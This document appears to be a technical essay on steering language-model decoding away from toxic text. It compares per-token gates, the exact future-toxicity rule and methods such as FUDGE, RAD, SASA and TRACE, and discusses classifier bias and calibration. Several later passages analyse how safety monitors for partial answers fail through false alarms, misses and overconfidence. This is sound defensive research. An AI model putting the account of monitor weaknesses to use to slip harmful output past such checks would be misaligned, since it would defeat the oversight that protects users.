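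In their tests with GPT-2, nine of 42 prompts led to text that needed repair, and these nine took 16 successful edits, or nearly two each. The software moves past the repaired position after each successful edit and scans the rest, so fixing a single token was often not enough. This suggests that the toxicity was sometimes spread over several tokens, although some of the later problems may have been new, because an edited model writes a different continuation. To guard against repairs that only move the toxic wording further along, the software also regenerates the whole sentence after each edit and undoes the edit if toxicity has risen, which happened for one of 17 edits.

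Singh and colleagues apply the test to complete continuations. They label a token toxic if removing it lowers the whole continuation's score by at least 0.5, then use the model's internal states at those tokens to find directions associated with toxicity. When they varied this cut-off between 0.3 and 0.8, the steered model's toxicity changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. This would make sense if toxicity usually depended on single words whose removal sharply lowers the score, but it isn't strong evidence of that, because the later stages of the method could produce similar steering from somewhat different sets of tokens.

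Single deletions give misleading results when tokens overlap in their effect or depend on each other. The scores in this table are again invented:

| Text | Full text | Second word deleted | Third word deleted | Both deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You stupid idiot | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| You bird brain | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

"Stupid" and "idiot" are each enough to make the text toxic, so deleting either one lowers the score by at most 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.5, the removal test labels no token as toxic, even though the text obviously is. "Bird" and "brain" are insulting only together, so deleting either lowers the score by at least 0.60, and the test labels both as toxic although neither is rude by itself. The two drops add up to 1.22, more than the score of the whole text. The number of tokens that a removal test labels is therefore a poor measure of how far the toxicity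 extends.

The procedure in FORGE avoids some of this by working from left to right. It would stop at "stupid", before scoring any text that included "idiot", and deal with "idiot" afterwards. But its five-token window doesn't cover distant clauses, and it deletes only tokens the model generated. In the sentence about the nap, it could never attribute any toxicity to "Your speech" because those words are in the prompt, even though there is no insult without them.

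Deletion also agreed rather badly with human judgement in the SemEval competition. One participant tried two ways of finding the words responsible for toxicity with the same type of neural network. Deleting words one at a time scored 38.3%, and using the network's attention weights, which indicate how much it draws on each word, scored 50.1%. Methods that test many combinations of deleted words scored between 59% and 60%, but they used other classifiers, so the combinations may not explain the higher scores.

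Lee and colleagues replace toxic words instead of deleting them. They trace each token's contribution through the layers of a toxicity classifier, mask every token whose contribution passes a threshold, and use a language model to fill the gaps. In their example, "An ugly life for an ugly man", removing one "ugly" would leave the other in place, but their method masks both. On the Jigsaw comments, which are overtly toxic, replacing a limited number of well-chosen words removed most of the measured toxicity, lowering the average from 0.738 to 0.200. An older method that fills gaps in the same way but selects the words differently reached 0.294. On the microaggression posts, the fall was proportionally smaller, from 0.258 to 0.110.

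Deleting groups of tokens would expose both patterns in the table, but the number of tests grows quickly. A 20-token continuation has 20 single tokens, 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of any size.

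## What would a sound token-by-token rule need to know?

A score for an unfinished text can measure either present or future toxicity. *Present toxicity* is how toxic the prefix already is. *Future toxicity* is the probability that the finished text will be toxic, given the prefix and the model that will continue it. With the invented numbers from the last section, "Your speech was a great help to everyone who needed a" has a present toxicity of 0.04 and a future toxicity of 0.80, which is why a gate on present toxicity can fire late. There is an exact rule for choosing tokens one at a time so that no finished text is toxic, and it needs only future toxicity and the model's own probabilities.

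### The exact rule

Suppose a model writes whole texts and we discard every toxic one. The texts we keep still occur in the model's own proportions, so if one was twice as likely as another before the sorting, it still is afterwards. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) describes this procedure, called rejection sampling, as the simplest unbiased way to make a model's output satisfy a constraint. Rejection sampling wastes a lot of work when many texts fail. A sound token-by-token rule would produce the same mix of texts without writing any that it has to discard.

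Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, derive such a rule from Bayes' theorem. Among the texts that end up non-toxic, the next token has the probability

p(token | prefix, non-toxic) ∝ p(token | prefix) × p(non-toxic | prefix + token)

The first factor is the model's own probability. The second is one minus the future toxicity, F, once the token is in place. So the rule multiplies each token's probability by 1 − F and rescales the results to add up to 1:

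p_exact(token) = p(token | prefix) × [1 − F(prefix + token)] / [1 − F(prefix)]

The denominator is this simple because the future toxicity of a prefix is the average of the future toxicities after each possible next token, weighted by the model's probabilities. When we multiply the steps together to get the probability of a whole text, each numerator cancels the next step's denominator. What remains is

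p_exact(text) = p(text) × [1 − F(text)] / [1 − F(prompt)]

For a finished text, F is 0 if the text is toxic and 1 if it is harmless. Toxic texts therefore get zero probability, and the probability of every harmless text rises by the same factor, exactly as in rejection sampling.

The exact rule applies at every decoding step and changes probabilities by degrees. The size of the change depends on how much the candidate tokens differ in future toxicity, not on how high that toxicity is. If every possible next token leads to a future toxicity of 0.9, the rule multiplies each probability by 0.1, which cancels in the rescaling, so nothing changes. The change can be large at a harmless-looking step where one word leads towards an insult and another leads away from it. A per-token gate on present toxicity does roughly the reverse, ignoring that step and intervening once the text already looks toxic.

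### Two tokens

Suppose the model can choose between two next tokens, A and B.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Present toxicity | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Future toxicity | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Probability × (1 − future toxicity) | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Probability under the exact rule | 0.44 | 0.56 |

In this example, the model chooses token A with probability 0.6 and token B with probability 0.4, and the text ends up toxic 50% of the time after A and 5% of the time after B. Neither token raises the text's present toxicity above 0.5, so a gate with that threshold does nothing. If nothing intervenes later, 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 32% of the texts end up toxic. The exact rule multiplies each token's probability by its chance of a non-toxic ending, which gives 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30 for A and 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 for B. Dividing each by their sum, 0.68, gives A a probability of about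 0.44 and B about 0.56, so B becomes the more likely token.

The rule doesn't ban A, because half of the texts that begin with A are harmless. Lowering A's probability from 0.60 to 0.44 would by itself reduce the toxic share only from 32% to about 25%. The rest of the reduction comes from later steps, where the rule makes harmless endings more likely for texts that began with A.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because A scores as less toxic than B but leads to toxic text more often. A threshold of 0.025 would block B, so the gate would always choose A, and the toxic share would rise to 50%.

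### Why a late veto distorts the text

The perfect gate in the previous section blocks only the token that would complete a toxic text. It lets no toxic text through, but 60% of the texts still begin with A, when the correct share is 44%. The error would be much larger if A's future toxicity were 0.99. The exact rule would then begin fewer than 2% of texts with A, while the gate would still begin 60% with it and force them all to use harmless endings. Those endings have a total probability of only 1% after A, so they often read badly.

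The same problem occurs when software makes a model write valid code or data by blocking, at each step, any token that would break the format. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a ban on words of more than five characters. A model under this ban can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but "mortg" already has five characters, so the obvious next token is blocked. Lipkin and colleagues detect such dead ends by a sharp drop in the total probability of the tokens still allowed, but by then the model has already begun a word it can't finish within the limit.

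In *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) define future validity as the probability that a text will end up valid, which corresponds to 1 − F in the exact rule. Blocking only the tokens that are invalid now sets this factor to 1 for all the others. They prove that this is correct only if future validity is the same for every allowed token.

Total variation distance measures the distortion, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. When Qwen3-8B, an open model, had to write short strings of balanced brackets, the distance from the exact distribution was 0.996. This case is extreme because the unconstrained model would produce a valid string only about once in ten million attempts. For small sets of valid strings in JSON, a common data format, the distance was between 0.17 and 0.68. Most of GPT-2's continuations of ordinary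 prompts are harmless, so a late veto should distort their distribution less. The distortion should grow when the prompt is already hostile and the most likely continuations are toxic.

### How to estimate future toxicity

Nobody can compute future toxicity exactly for a large language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible continuations of 20 tokens. A practical rule therefore needs an estimate for each candidate token.

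*FUDGE* (short for "future discriminators for generation"; Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier to make this estimate. The training data are all the prefixes of finished texts, each given the label of the full text. In a version for toxicity, "Your speech was a great help" would be labeled toxic if it came from a comment that ended with the nap, and harmless if it came from a sincere compliment. Since the classifier can't match both labels, its best output is the share of such openings that end up toxic, which is the future toxicity. At each decoding step, FUDGE multiplies the model's probabilities by the classifier's and rescales. The method can't guarantee the result, because the classifier is approximate and scores only the 200 likeliest tokens.

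Yang and Klein didn't test toxicity in their main experiments, but one of their tasks shows the value of looking ahead. The model had to complete a rhyming couplet with a ten-syllable line that had the right metre and ended a sentence. FUDGE succeeded on 44% of 154 couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets, compared with 21% for a model fine-tuned for the task and none for PPLM, the gradient method that considers only the next token. In one couplet, the line had to rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables, FUDGE wrote "pretty" before "clear", which put the rhyme on the tenth syllable instead of the eighth. PPLM's zero also reflects its very poor predictors of metre and rhyme, which read the model's hidden states.

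Future toxicity also depends on who or what finishes the text. A classifier trained on online comments learns how commenters tend to finish a sentence, and a language model may finish it differently. For the couplets, Yang and Klein instead trained their predictors on ten million samples from the same model they later steered.

Another approach, *rectification*, borrows the idea of a dead end from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems through rewards. Cao, Fatemi and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Features for Efficient Multi-Subject Controlled Text Generation*, define a β-dead-end as a prefix from which an unwanted ending follows with a probability of at least β. If a token leads to one, its own probability must not exceed 1 − β. To put this into practice, they assign a reward of −1 to a toxic finished text and 0 to everything else. The expected reward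 after a token, Q, is then minus the probability of a toxic ending, and the rule becomes a cap:

p(token) ≤ 1 + Q(prefix, token)

Q depends on how the later tokens are chosen. The optimal Q assumes the best possible later choices, so it counts only toxicity that none of them could avoid. Since a harmless continuation nearly always exists, a rule based on this Q would seldom restrict anything. Cao and colleagues note that a Q learned for ordinary, imperfect choices gives similar guarantees. This learned Q equals −F, which makes the cap 1 − F.

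In the two-token example, A's cap is 0.50 and B's is 0.95, so A's probability must fall from 0.60 to 0.50. The exact rule lowers it further, to 0.44. The cap also does not reduce the probability of rare tokens. For example, a token with a probability of 0.1 and a future toxicity of 0.8 is already below its cap of 0.2, whereas the exact rule would multiply its weight by 0.2. Several such tokens together could still carry substantial risk.

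Cao and colleagues compared two ways to learn Q. One uses the final outcome as the target for every prefix, much like FUDGE. The other uses the current estimate for the next prefix, so that information about the ending passes back to earlier prefixes. They found no substantial difference in performance. They also introduced a way to split Q into a prediction of how the text will end and a set of weights for what counts as unwanted, so that a new definition of toxicity requires changing only the weights.

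### Three methods and what their scores predict

**MIL-Decoding** (Zhang and Wan, 2023) scores the present toxicity of each token. It uses multiple instance learning, a technique for data in which groups of items are labelled but the individual items are not. Each group is a comment, labelled toxic or not, and the items are its tokens. The network learns which tokens are toxic in context by predicting the comment's label from scores for its tokens. During generation, the system adds each likely next token to the prefix, scores it, and lowers the probability of the toxic ones. It sets scores below 0.1 to zero to protect fluency. Tokens A and B would get nearly the same score, so the method would do almost nothing to favour B.

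On GPT-2 Medium, toxicity probability fell from 35% to 7%, while perplexity rose from 34.28 to 42.13. The automatic scores need some caution because Zhang and Wan also report an average maximum toxicity of 0.81 for the unsteered model, which could not exceed 0.675 if only 35% of prompts ever reached 0.5. In their human ratings, which are better evidence, toxicity fell from 0.52 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 2, the lowest of the six systems, and fluency fell from 3.76 to 3.25 out of 5. A score for present toxicity can therefore greatly reduce toxicity if the system applies it to every candidate before choosing.

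**Reward-augmented decoding** (RAD; Deng and Raffel, 2023) estimates future toxicity with a small GPT-2, trained on two million online comments to predict the finished comment's label from every prefix. This is FUDGE's method, except that later prefixes count for more in training, so in a comment of 20 tokens the last six carry half the total weight. Deng and Raffel want the score to capture both current and future alignment with the goal, and this weighting favours accuracy near the end, where present and future toxicity are nearly the same.

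RAD multiplies each candidate's probability by e^(β × reward), where the exact rule would multiply it by 1 − F. If the reward equals 1 − F, setting β to 10 lowers A's probability to less than 2%, compared with 44% under the exact rule. Published tests use β values up to 500. High values also magnify trivial differences between tokens. If two tokens have future toxicities of 0.01 and 0.03, the exact rule shifts the odds between them by 2%, while RAD with β at 100 shifts them more than sevenfold. This probably explains some of the loss of fluency at high settings. A strong correction can still help by compensating for a classifier that understates risk.

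Deng and Raffel rescored the older methods and found that RAD had the lowest average maximum toxicity of any, including methods that retrain the model. RAD added about 3% to the computation for a model with 65 billion parameters, but more than tripled it for GPT-2 Large.

**SASA** (self-disciplined autoregressive sampling) scores present toxicity but, like RAD, acts at every step and by degrees. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, later published at ICLR 2025, draw a flat boundary between toxic and harmless comments in the language model's own hidden states. The score is the distance from that boundary,

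m = w · (g(prefix + token) − b) / ‖w‖

where g is the hidden state at the last token, w is the direction that separates the two groups, and b is the midpoint between their averages. No second model is needed. The training labels describe finished comments, so the score treats the prefix as if it were complete. But g is also the state from which the model computes its next token, so it may carry some information about what is coming.

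The headline result is that SASA produced less toxic text than RAD on the most provocative prompts. Ko and colleagues ran both methods at five strengths, which makes it possible to compare them at similar perplexity:

| Model and prompts | RAD: average maximum toxicity (perplexity) | SASA: average maximum toxicity (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, non-toxic | 0.114 (10.05) | 0.191 (10.16) |
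| Llama-2-7B, non-toxic | 0.143 (6.41) | 0.188 (7.01) |
| Llama-2-7B, provocative | 0.481 (7.33) | 0.426 (7.20) |

On non-toxic prompts, RAD, which looks ahead, does better than SASA for the same loss of fluency. On provocative prompts, SASA does better at high strength, but RAD was ahead at slightly lower perplexity (0.550 at 6.86, against SASA's 0.624 at 6.75). This pattern would make sense if looking ahead mattered most before the toxicity begins. However, the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because RAD's classifier is a small GPT-2 and SASA uses the hidden states of the model it steers.

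Ko and colleagues also combined SASA with a hard veto on 403 offensive words. On the provocative prompts, average maximum toxicity fell from 0.426 to 0.178, but perplexity rose from 7.20 to 19.66. One would expect a late veto to raise perplexity, because the banned words are often the most likely ones after a prompt full of swearing.

### Better lookahead and a different cut-off

TRACE, a system by Weng and colleagues, first trains a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of text, to approximate the language model. It pairs this with a classifier that gives each vocabulary token a fixed weight between 0 and 1 and scores a text by multiplying its tokens' weights. Because both parts are simple, TRACE can compute the exact average score over all the hidden Markov model's possible continuations, working backwards from the last token and storing the results before generation starts.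 This average is still only an approximation for the original language model.

For GPT-2 Large, TRACE lowered toxicity probability from 25.4% to 2.6%, while perplexity rose only from 25.57 to 27.51 and generation took about 10% longer. This is striking because its classifier weighs every word separately and so can't recognise "waste of space" as an insult. Weng and colleagues conclude that exact lookahead with a crude classifier can match or beat approximate lookahead with a neural one. Their comparison with older methods is weaker than it looks, because it mixes old and new Perspective scores. They list DExperts at 12.8%, but Ko and colleagues reprint a rescored figure of 2.1%. The improvement over unsteered GPT-2 and the small loss of fluency are more convincing.

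Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, come closest to separating the signal from the hard cut-off. They keep a threshold at every token but apply it to the probability that the finished answer will be safe:

> If 1 − F(prefix + token) ≥ c, allow the token at its usual relative probability; otherwise, remove it.

With perfect estimates, this rule never runs out of allowed tokens once a text is above the threshold, which a gate on present toxicity can't guarantee. The future safety of a prefix is an average over its possible next tokens, so at least one of them must be at least as safe as the prefix. At the final token, future safety is either 0 or 1, so any c above zero keeps every finished text safe. A higher c makes the filter act earlier, and a c close to zero turns it into the late veto. In the example, a c of 0.6 would remove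 A immediately, while a c of 0.4 would allow it and leave the correction to later steps.

Einbinder and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how often the filter disturbs answers that would have been safe without it. If every prompt has a 90% chance of a safe answer, the filter affects at most 2.8% of safe answers when c is 0.2 and at most 11% when c is 0.5. These limits assume that the true probabilities are known. When the probabilities are estimated, the researchers choose the threshold using a separate set of safe answers.

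The experiments used three models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 4 E4B, and measured the harmlessness of answers to users, which is broader than toxicity. A small network predicted from each model's hidden states whether the answer would end up safe. The competing methods used the same predictions to adjust probabilities by degrees. The hard filter kept answers closer to what the model would have written without steering, and it balanced safety and helpfulness at least as well as the other methods.

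The filter also did better than one graded method, controlled decoding, in 14 of 15 comparisons with varying amounts of noise in the predictions. That count somewhat overstates the filter's advantage, because controlled decoding ran at the weakest of its five strengths, a setting chosen to match the two methods' implied safety levels.

### Where the fault lies

A token-by-token rule can be sound in principle. The exact rule chooses one token at a time and never checks the finished text, yet it gives the same distribution as discarding every toxic text. This weakens Yang and colleagues' explanation for their gate's poor result. Toxic content may well span many tokens, but a score for future toxicity can change before the span is complete.

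A hard cut-off doesn't by itself explain the result either, because Einbinder and colleagues' filter uses one and works well. A cut-off loses information by treating a token just above the threshold the same as a clearly safe one, but the loss seems tolerable when the score measures the right thing.

Scoring present toxicity is the more serious weakness, and a cut-off makes it worse. MIL-Decoding and SASA get good results from present toxicity by comparing candidates at every step. Like always-on steering in the 2022 experiment, they can use differences in score that a gate discards. A score that predicts future toxicity would rise earlier, while the model still has plausible ways to avoid the insult. None of these studies has run the obvious test, which is to put a future-toxicity score into the 2022 gate and change nothing else.

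In practice, the accuracy of the estimate limits token-by-token control. Nie and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within δ of the true probability of a valid ending, and the average of that probability over the allowed tokens is v, then the error in the next-token distribution is at most δ / (v − δ). For toxicity estimates that are off by up to 0.05, this limit is 8% when the average chance of a harmless ending is 0.68, as in the example with A and B. When that chance is only 0.10, the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. The rule is therefore least dependable after a hostile prompt, where methods that sample and compare several whole or partial texts are more useful.

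## How do classifier errors and the threshold combine?

A per-token gate acts on its classifier's scores even when they are wrong. A *false alarm*, a high score on harmless text, makes the gate steer unnecessarily, which can reduce fluency or change the meaning. A *miss*, a low score on toxic text, leaves that text uncorrected. Always-on steering has no misses of this kind because it acts regardless of the score. Lowering the gate threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and how many false alarms it adds for each miss it avoids depends on the classifier.

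### Errors on finished text

Classifier scores can differ from human judgement even on finished text, which is easier to classify than unfinished text. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) detoxified a model with 1.4 billion parameters in three ways: by removing toxic documents from its training data, by rejecting toxic drafts, and by steering with PPLM. For each version, at least three people rated each of 300 continuations, selected to include many with high Perspective scores. Average human and automatic scores fell together, so the methods worked. But among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, the raters found far fewer toxic ones than the scores implied, and this gap grew with stronger detoxification, until most of these high scores were false alarms.

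As toxic text becomes rarer, a larger share of a classifier's alarms are false, even if the classifier is no worse than before. Suppose that in every 1,000 texts it flags 90 toxic ones and 10 harmless ones, so a tenth of its alarms are false. If detoxification reduces the 90 to 5 and the classifier still flags 10 harmless texts, two thirds of its alarms are false.

The false alarms also cluster around certain subjects. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the untreated model's continuations and in 4.1% of its continuations that scored above 0.5. In the model with the most heavily filtered training data, the word appeared in 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and the rest unclear.

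Dialect has a similar effect. Perspective scored 27.9% of tweets in African American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in White-aligned English. The tweets might differ in content as well as dialect, so a second comparison is more informative. When Welbl and colleagues used the tweets as prompts for the untreated model, the toxicity probability was 0.72 for African American English and 0.59 for White-aligned English, but human raters gave the continuations almost equal toxicity scores (0.11 and 0.10). The raters scored only 100 continuations per setting, so they could have missed a small difference.

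Part of the problem is the labels that classifiers learn from. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect. No choice of threshold fully fixes this. In *How AI Fails* (2025), one classifier's false-alarm rate is higher for African American English at all but the most extreme thresholds. The median score was about 0.05 for posts in that dialect and close to zero for standard English. On this classifier's scale, a threshold of 0.005 would flag more than half of the posts in African American English.

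Newer classifiers are more accurate, but their errors are still uneven across groups. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested whether four current language models could detect hate speech in sentences that were identical except for the group mentioned. Each model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and harmless cases) was above 0.95, but two models missed hate against women more often than hate against the other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One of these two didn't flag "I really can't stand women like you" but flagged the same sentence about every other group. When it missed such sentences, it usually explained them as personal dislike or remarks about an individual. Adding a definition that lists sex as a protected characteristic didn't close the gap. A toxicity classifier might do better on this sentence, since rudeness to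 one person also counts as toxic.

Some groups also appeared to attract more false alarms than others on the full test, largely because it includes reclaimed slurs only for some groups. These differences mostly disappeared when the sentences were identical across groups. So harmless identity terms may cause fewer false alarms than they used to, at least for these models on short test sentences.

A second classifier may add little because it can make the same errors as the first. All four models were wrong on the same item 9.5 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Wang and Song trace many of these shared errors to abuse of individuals, which the models count as hate speech and the benchmark doesn't, so some are disagreements about the definition of hate speech.

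Classifiers miss toxic text most often when the hostility is implied. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses hate speech that depends on background knowledge. They also cite a test on tweets by members of the US Congress, in which Perspective's F1 against human judgements of incivility was at most 0.33 at any threshold. Lowering the threshold can catch toxic texts that scored just below the old one, but it can't separate toxic from harmless texts with the same score.

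The small classifier used in PPLM makes errors. Welbl and colleagues trained one on their model's hidden states and measured an F1 of 0.78. If it made equal numbers of false positives and false negatives, it would miss 22% of toxic comments, and 22% of the comments it flagged would be non-toxic. The F1 fell to 0.73 when the underlying model had been trained on heavily filtered text, which suggests that a model exposed to less toxicity also provides weaker signals for detecting it. The gate in the 2022 experiment used a different classifier, which read GPT-2's hidden states and may have been more or less accurate.

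Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for access to Perspective after February 2026, before the service's closure at the end of December. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets. These scores keep old results available for comparison, but anyone who repeats the 2022 experiment after the closure will need another toxicity classifier, which will make different errors.

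### Errors on unfinished text

Cutting text short creates new errors. Welbl and colleagues noticed that stopping after a fixed number of tokens can split the last word and leave an offensive fragment, such as the first three letters of "assistant". A per-token gate can receive such fragments in the middle of any sentence.

Three recent studies measured how well classifiers work on partial text. They covered harmfulness in general, including instructions for crimes, rather than toxicity alone, and tested the classifiers on chatbot answers that were often hundreds of words long.

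In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on complete answers and then applied them after every token. An answer counted as harmful once the classifier had flagged a set number of tokens, between 1 and 10. The table gives the macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers.

| Underlying model | Trained on complete answers, one check at the end | Trained on complete answers, checks after every token | Trained for partial answers |
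|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 96.4% | 93.2% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 95.7% | 88.8% | 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 98.2% | 87.8% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 92.8% | 78.6% | 97.5% |

The loss in the third column consists mostly of false alarms. The largest classifier flagged about 7% of harmless answers when it read them whole, and 37% when it checked them after every token. The share of harmful answers it caught rose from 92% to 98%. Li and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms to training the classifier on complete text but using it to score incomplete text. Repeated checking probably contributes too, because each check is another chance to raise a false alarm.

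Their own monitor, in the last column, is trained on labels for single tokens and for the whole answer, with an added penalty for contradictions between the two. The monitor made up most or all of the loss, and on average it needed only the first 18% of an answer. However, the token labels are crude, because they mark content words such as nouns and verbs in each harmful sentence as harmful, but not function words. The test answers also came from the same collection as the training answers. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest version's F1 for unsafe answers was only 59.8% to 83.4% on three other sets of answers.

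Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result for ordinary classifiers in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. They trained five classifiers on complete answers and tested them on the first 10%, 20% and so on of each answer. Their main measure was AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of alarms that are correct) against recall (the share of harmful answers that the classifier catches) at every possible threshold. After 30% of an answer, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of their full-text AUPRC. The best one, Llama Guard, scored 0.05 on the prompt alone, 0.78 after 30% of the answer and 0.885 on the full text.

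The two studies are compatible because a classifier can rank unfinished answers well while scoring too many harmless ones above the threshold. AUPRC measures how well a classifier ranks harmful answers above harmless ones at a given length, and it doesn't depend on a particular threshold. Li and colleagues tested a fixed decision rule at every token. In an extreme case from Mishra and colleagues' data, Llama Guard flagged almost everything when it had only the prompt and used the threshold chosen for complete answers. They didn't run a full monitor, so it is unknown how many safe answers one would have stopped.

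The 30% figure can't be carried over to toxicity, partly because the kind of harm is different. Mishra and colleagues label an answer as harmful if it complies with a malicious request, and the first few words often show whether the model is complying or refusing. GPT-2's continuations have no such opening, and an insult can appear at the fifteenth token of twenty.

Fang and colleagues studied 300 answers with easy-to-locate harmful passages, in which human annotators marked the first token with explicitly harmful content. Two monitors trained on token labels, one of them from Li and colleagues, tended to fire well before that token. Fang and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to keywords.

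That may be right, but a monitor that estimates future toxicity should also raise alarms early. The answers in this test were harmful, so the early alarms could be correct predictions or false alarms that happened to match the outcome. Testing the monitor on harmless answers with similar openings would help show which.

The paper's own system, NExT-Guard, needs no token labels. It takes a classifier built for finished text and uses a sparse autoencoder to break the classifier's hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It then selects the features, typically 32, that best separate unsafe from safe samples, and adds up their weighted activity at each token. Its average F1 on answers was 84.3%, compared with 77.0% for the best monitor trained on token labels, but nearly all of the lead came from one of the three data sets. Its alarms came close to the marked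 starts of the harmful passages, which is good timing for a monitor that stops the text, though a gate that steers the text may need to act earlier.

### What does a score of 0.005 mean?

The gate in the 2022 experiment had a threshold of 0.005. It is tempting to read this as a rule to intervene whenever the chance of toxicity exceeds half a percent. That reading requires a *calibrated* classifier, one whose scores match how often it is right:

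P(toxic | score = p) = p

Weather forecasts work the same way. If a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. For classifiers, the usual test is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the predictions into groups by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the differences:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

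Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b, and N is the total. Suppose 80 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 95% but are right 80% of the time, while the other 20 have an average confidence of 60% and are right 55% of the time. The error is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5 = 13 percentage points.

Actual classifiers often do no better than this. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine language models trained to detect unsafe prompts or answers. Even the best had an average calibration error of 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on answers, and the models tended to be overconfident. On prompts designed to defeat safety measures, one model classified accurately, with an F1 of 92.8%, but had a calibration error of 34.9%. These models differ from the small classifier in UDDIA, but the results show that good calibration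 can't be assumed.

If the classifier is overconfident, its score of 0.005 could be far too low. A common remedy, *temperature scaling*, divides the log-odds of each score by a constant. If the right constant were 2, the log-odds of 0.005 would change from −5.3 to −2.65, which is a probability of 6.6%. A standard calibration test might not reveal the problem if it groups scores into ranges of width 0.1, because 0.005 and 0.09 would fall in the same group.

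A change in how common toxicity is could have the opposite effect. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on data that is half toxic, and someone applies it to text that is 2% toxic but otherwise similar. The correct odds of toxicity are the classifier's odds divided by 49, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 2% chance of toxicity, and a score of 0.005 to about 0.01%. Perspective may have this problem. Welbl and colleagues call its scores calibrated, but Jigsaw normalised them on a data set that was half toxic, so they could be accurate for that data set and badly off for a language model's output.

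It is also unclear which event the probability would refer to. UDDIA's classifier was trained on labels for complete comments, so at best its score is the probability that the words so far would count as a toxic comment. This differs from the probability that the next word will be offensive or that later text will be toxic.

The threshold itself came from tuning, so it also reflects a trade-off. With calibrated scores, the best threshold follows from the costs. If a miss costs c_m and a needless correction costs c_f, intervening is worthwhile when

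p × c_m > (1 − p) × c_f, that is, when p > c_f / (c_f + c_m)

If the classifier were calibrated and the correction always worked, a threshold of 0.005 would mean that a miss counts as 199 times as bad as a needless correction. Without calibration, it is only the point on this classifier's scale that gave the results the researchers preferred. Temperature scaling could change the threshold from 0.005 to 0.066 without changing any decisions, because it keeps the scores in the same order. Two gates that use 0.005 with different classifiers, like those of Yang and colleagues and of Kim and Cho, may therefore intervene at very different rates.

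### How many interventions are warranted?

Detection and false-alarm rates are more informative than the threshold. Suppose that 2% of decoding steps are toxic, and that at the chosen threshold the classifier detects 80% of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless steps. In 1,000 steps, 20 are toxic and the gate catches 16. Of the 980 harmless steps, it flags 49. It therefore intervenes 65 times, and 16 of those interventions, about 25%, are warranted. In general,

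warranted share = π × d / [π × d + (1 − π) × f]

where π is the share of toxic steps, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share depends heavily on how common toxicity is:

| Toxic steps | False-alarm rate | Interventions per 1,000 steps | Warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 5% | 52 | 3% |
| 2% | 5% | 65 | 25% |
| 2% | 1% | 26 | 62% |
| 20% | 5% | 200 | 80% |

The detection rate is 80% in every row. With the same classifier and threshold, an intervention is usually a mistake in a text about gardening and usually justified after a hostile prompt.

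The same thing happens with real data. In the test set of Mishra and colleagues, 3.56% of the answers were harmful. Llama Guard caught 87.6% of them when it read complete answers, but 25.1% of its alarms were false. These figures imply that it flagged only about 1.1% of the harmless answers.

By this measure, 25% of the gate's interventions are warranted, compared with 2% for always-on steering, which intervenes at all 1,000 steps. The gate reduces needless corrections from 980 to 49, but it misses four steps where correction is warranted.

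Those misses matter most for the 2022 result. A false alarm triggers a correction away from toxicity, which may make the text less fluent or change its meaning but is unlikely to make it toxic. If classifier error explains why the gate let through more toxic text than always-on steering, the errors must have been mainly misses. A very low threshold should have kept misses rare, unless the classifier scored some dangerous steps at practically zero.

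This could happen if the danger begins before the text looks toxic. If, in the example, two harmless-looking steps lead up to each of the 20 toxic ones, and steering at those steps would also help, then 60 steps need correction instead of 20. The classifier still catches 16 of the toxic steps and flags 5% of the other 40, for a total of 18 out of 60. Its detection rate drops from 80% to 30% without any change in its scores. The two explanations that Yang and colleagues offer, toxicity that spans many tokens and an imperfect classifier, can therefore describe the same failure.

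### From one step to a whole continuation

A false-alarm rate that looks small for one step can add up over a text. If each of n harmless steps has an independent probability f of a false alarm, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

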